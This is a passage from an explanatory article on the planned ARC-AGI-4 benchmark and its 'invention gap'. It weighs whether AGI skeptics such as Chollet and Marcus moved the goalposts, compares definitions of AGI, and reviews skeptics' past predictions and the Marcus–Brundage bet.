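ARC Prize is now trying to measure this kind of work. Faisal reports that it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. The foundation calls the lack of this ability the "invention gap". Case and Danger say the new version is about open-ended innovation.

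ARC-AGI-4's designers will have to decide how to recognize a new idea. If a program can check whether an invention works, companies can train on similar tasks, and scores may rise as they did on earlier versions. If people or other models have to judge it, the scores will be less reliable. A human baseline will also be harder to get. ARC Prize was able to show that ordinary people solve its puzzles and games, but most people rarely invent anything new to the world, so a test that required this would demand more than the general intelligence people have.

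### Whether the goalposts moved

Each time models pass a test, skeptics say something else matters more, which their critics call moving the goalposts. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and Marcus replied that Huang had given no evidence or definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* compares Huang's claim to marketing, but it also accuses Marcus of helping to write one definition of AGI and then shifting to ten more demanding requirements.

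We can judge the charge fairly by asking whether a skeptic stated the new requirement before models met the old one. ARC Prize does well by this standard. It said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturation would not prove AGI, and Chollet had said much the same of his first benchmark in 2019. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* mentions that the foundation was already working on ARC-AGI-4 in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% was the best score on ARC-AGI-3, so ARC-AGI-4 is not a hurried response to Astra.

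The foundation hasn't made its definition of AGI stricter either. It still defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the foundation with Chollet, said of Astra that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", which leaves open the possibility that it is. OpenAI's definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", is less precise. An expert interviewed by Information Age asked which humans it meant, what the systems had to be smarter at, and what tools and memory they could use. The harness dispute shows how much tools and memory can matter.

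Critics have a stronger case against the skeptics' predictions than against their definition. Chollet doubted in June 2024 that a language model would soon reach 80% on ARC-AGI-1, and o3-preview did so within six months. ARC Prize then expected people to stay ahead in action efficiency, and they lost that lead within six months as well. These mistakes don't make the definition wrong, but the skeptics, and anyone who relies on their judgment, should be less confident about the next limit they predict. ARC Prize openly reported its failed expectation in the same article as Astra's score.

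Marcus's ten requirements come from a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI would manage ten tasks. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. That is a reasonable objection to using them as a definition, since a person of ordinary intelligence would fail those tasks too. But the bet is more useful as a prediction than most of what either side has said, because both men committed themselves in advance. As of September 2026, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten.
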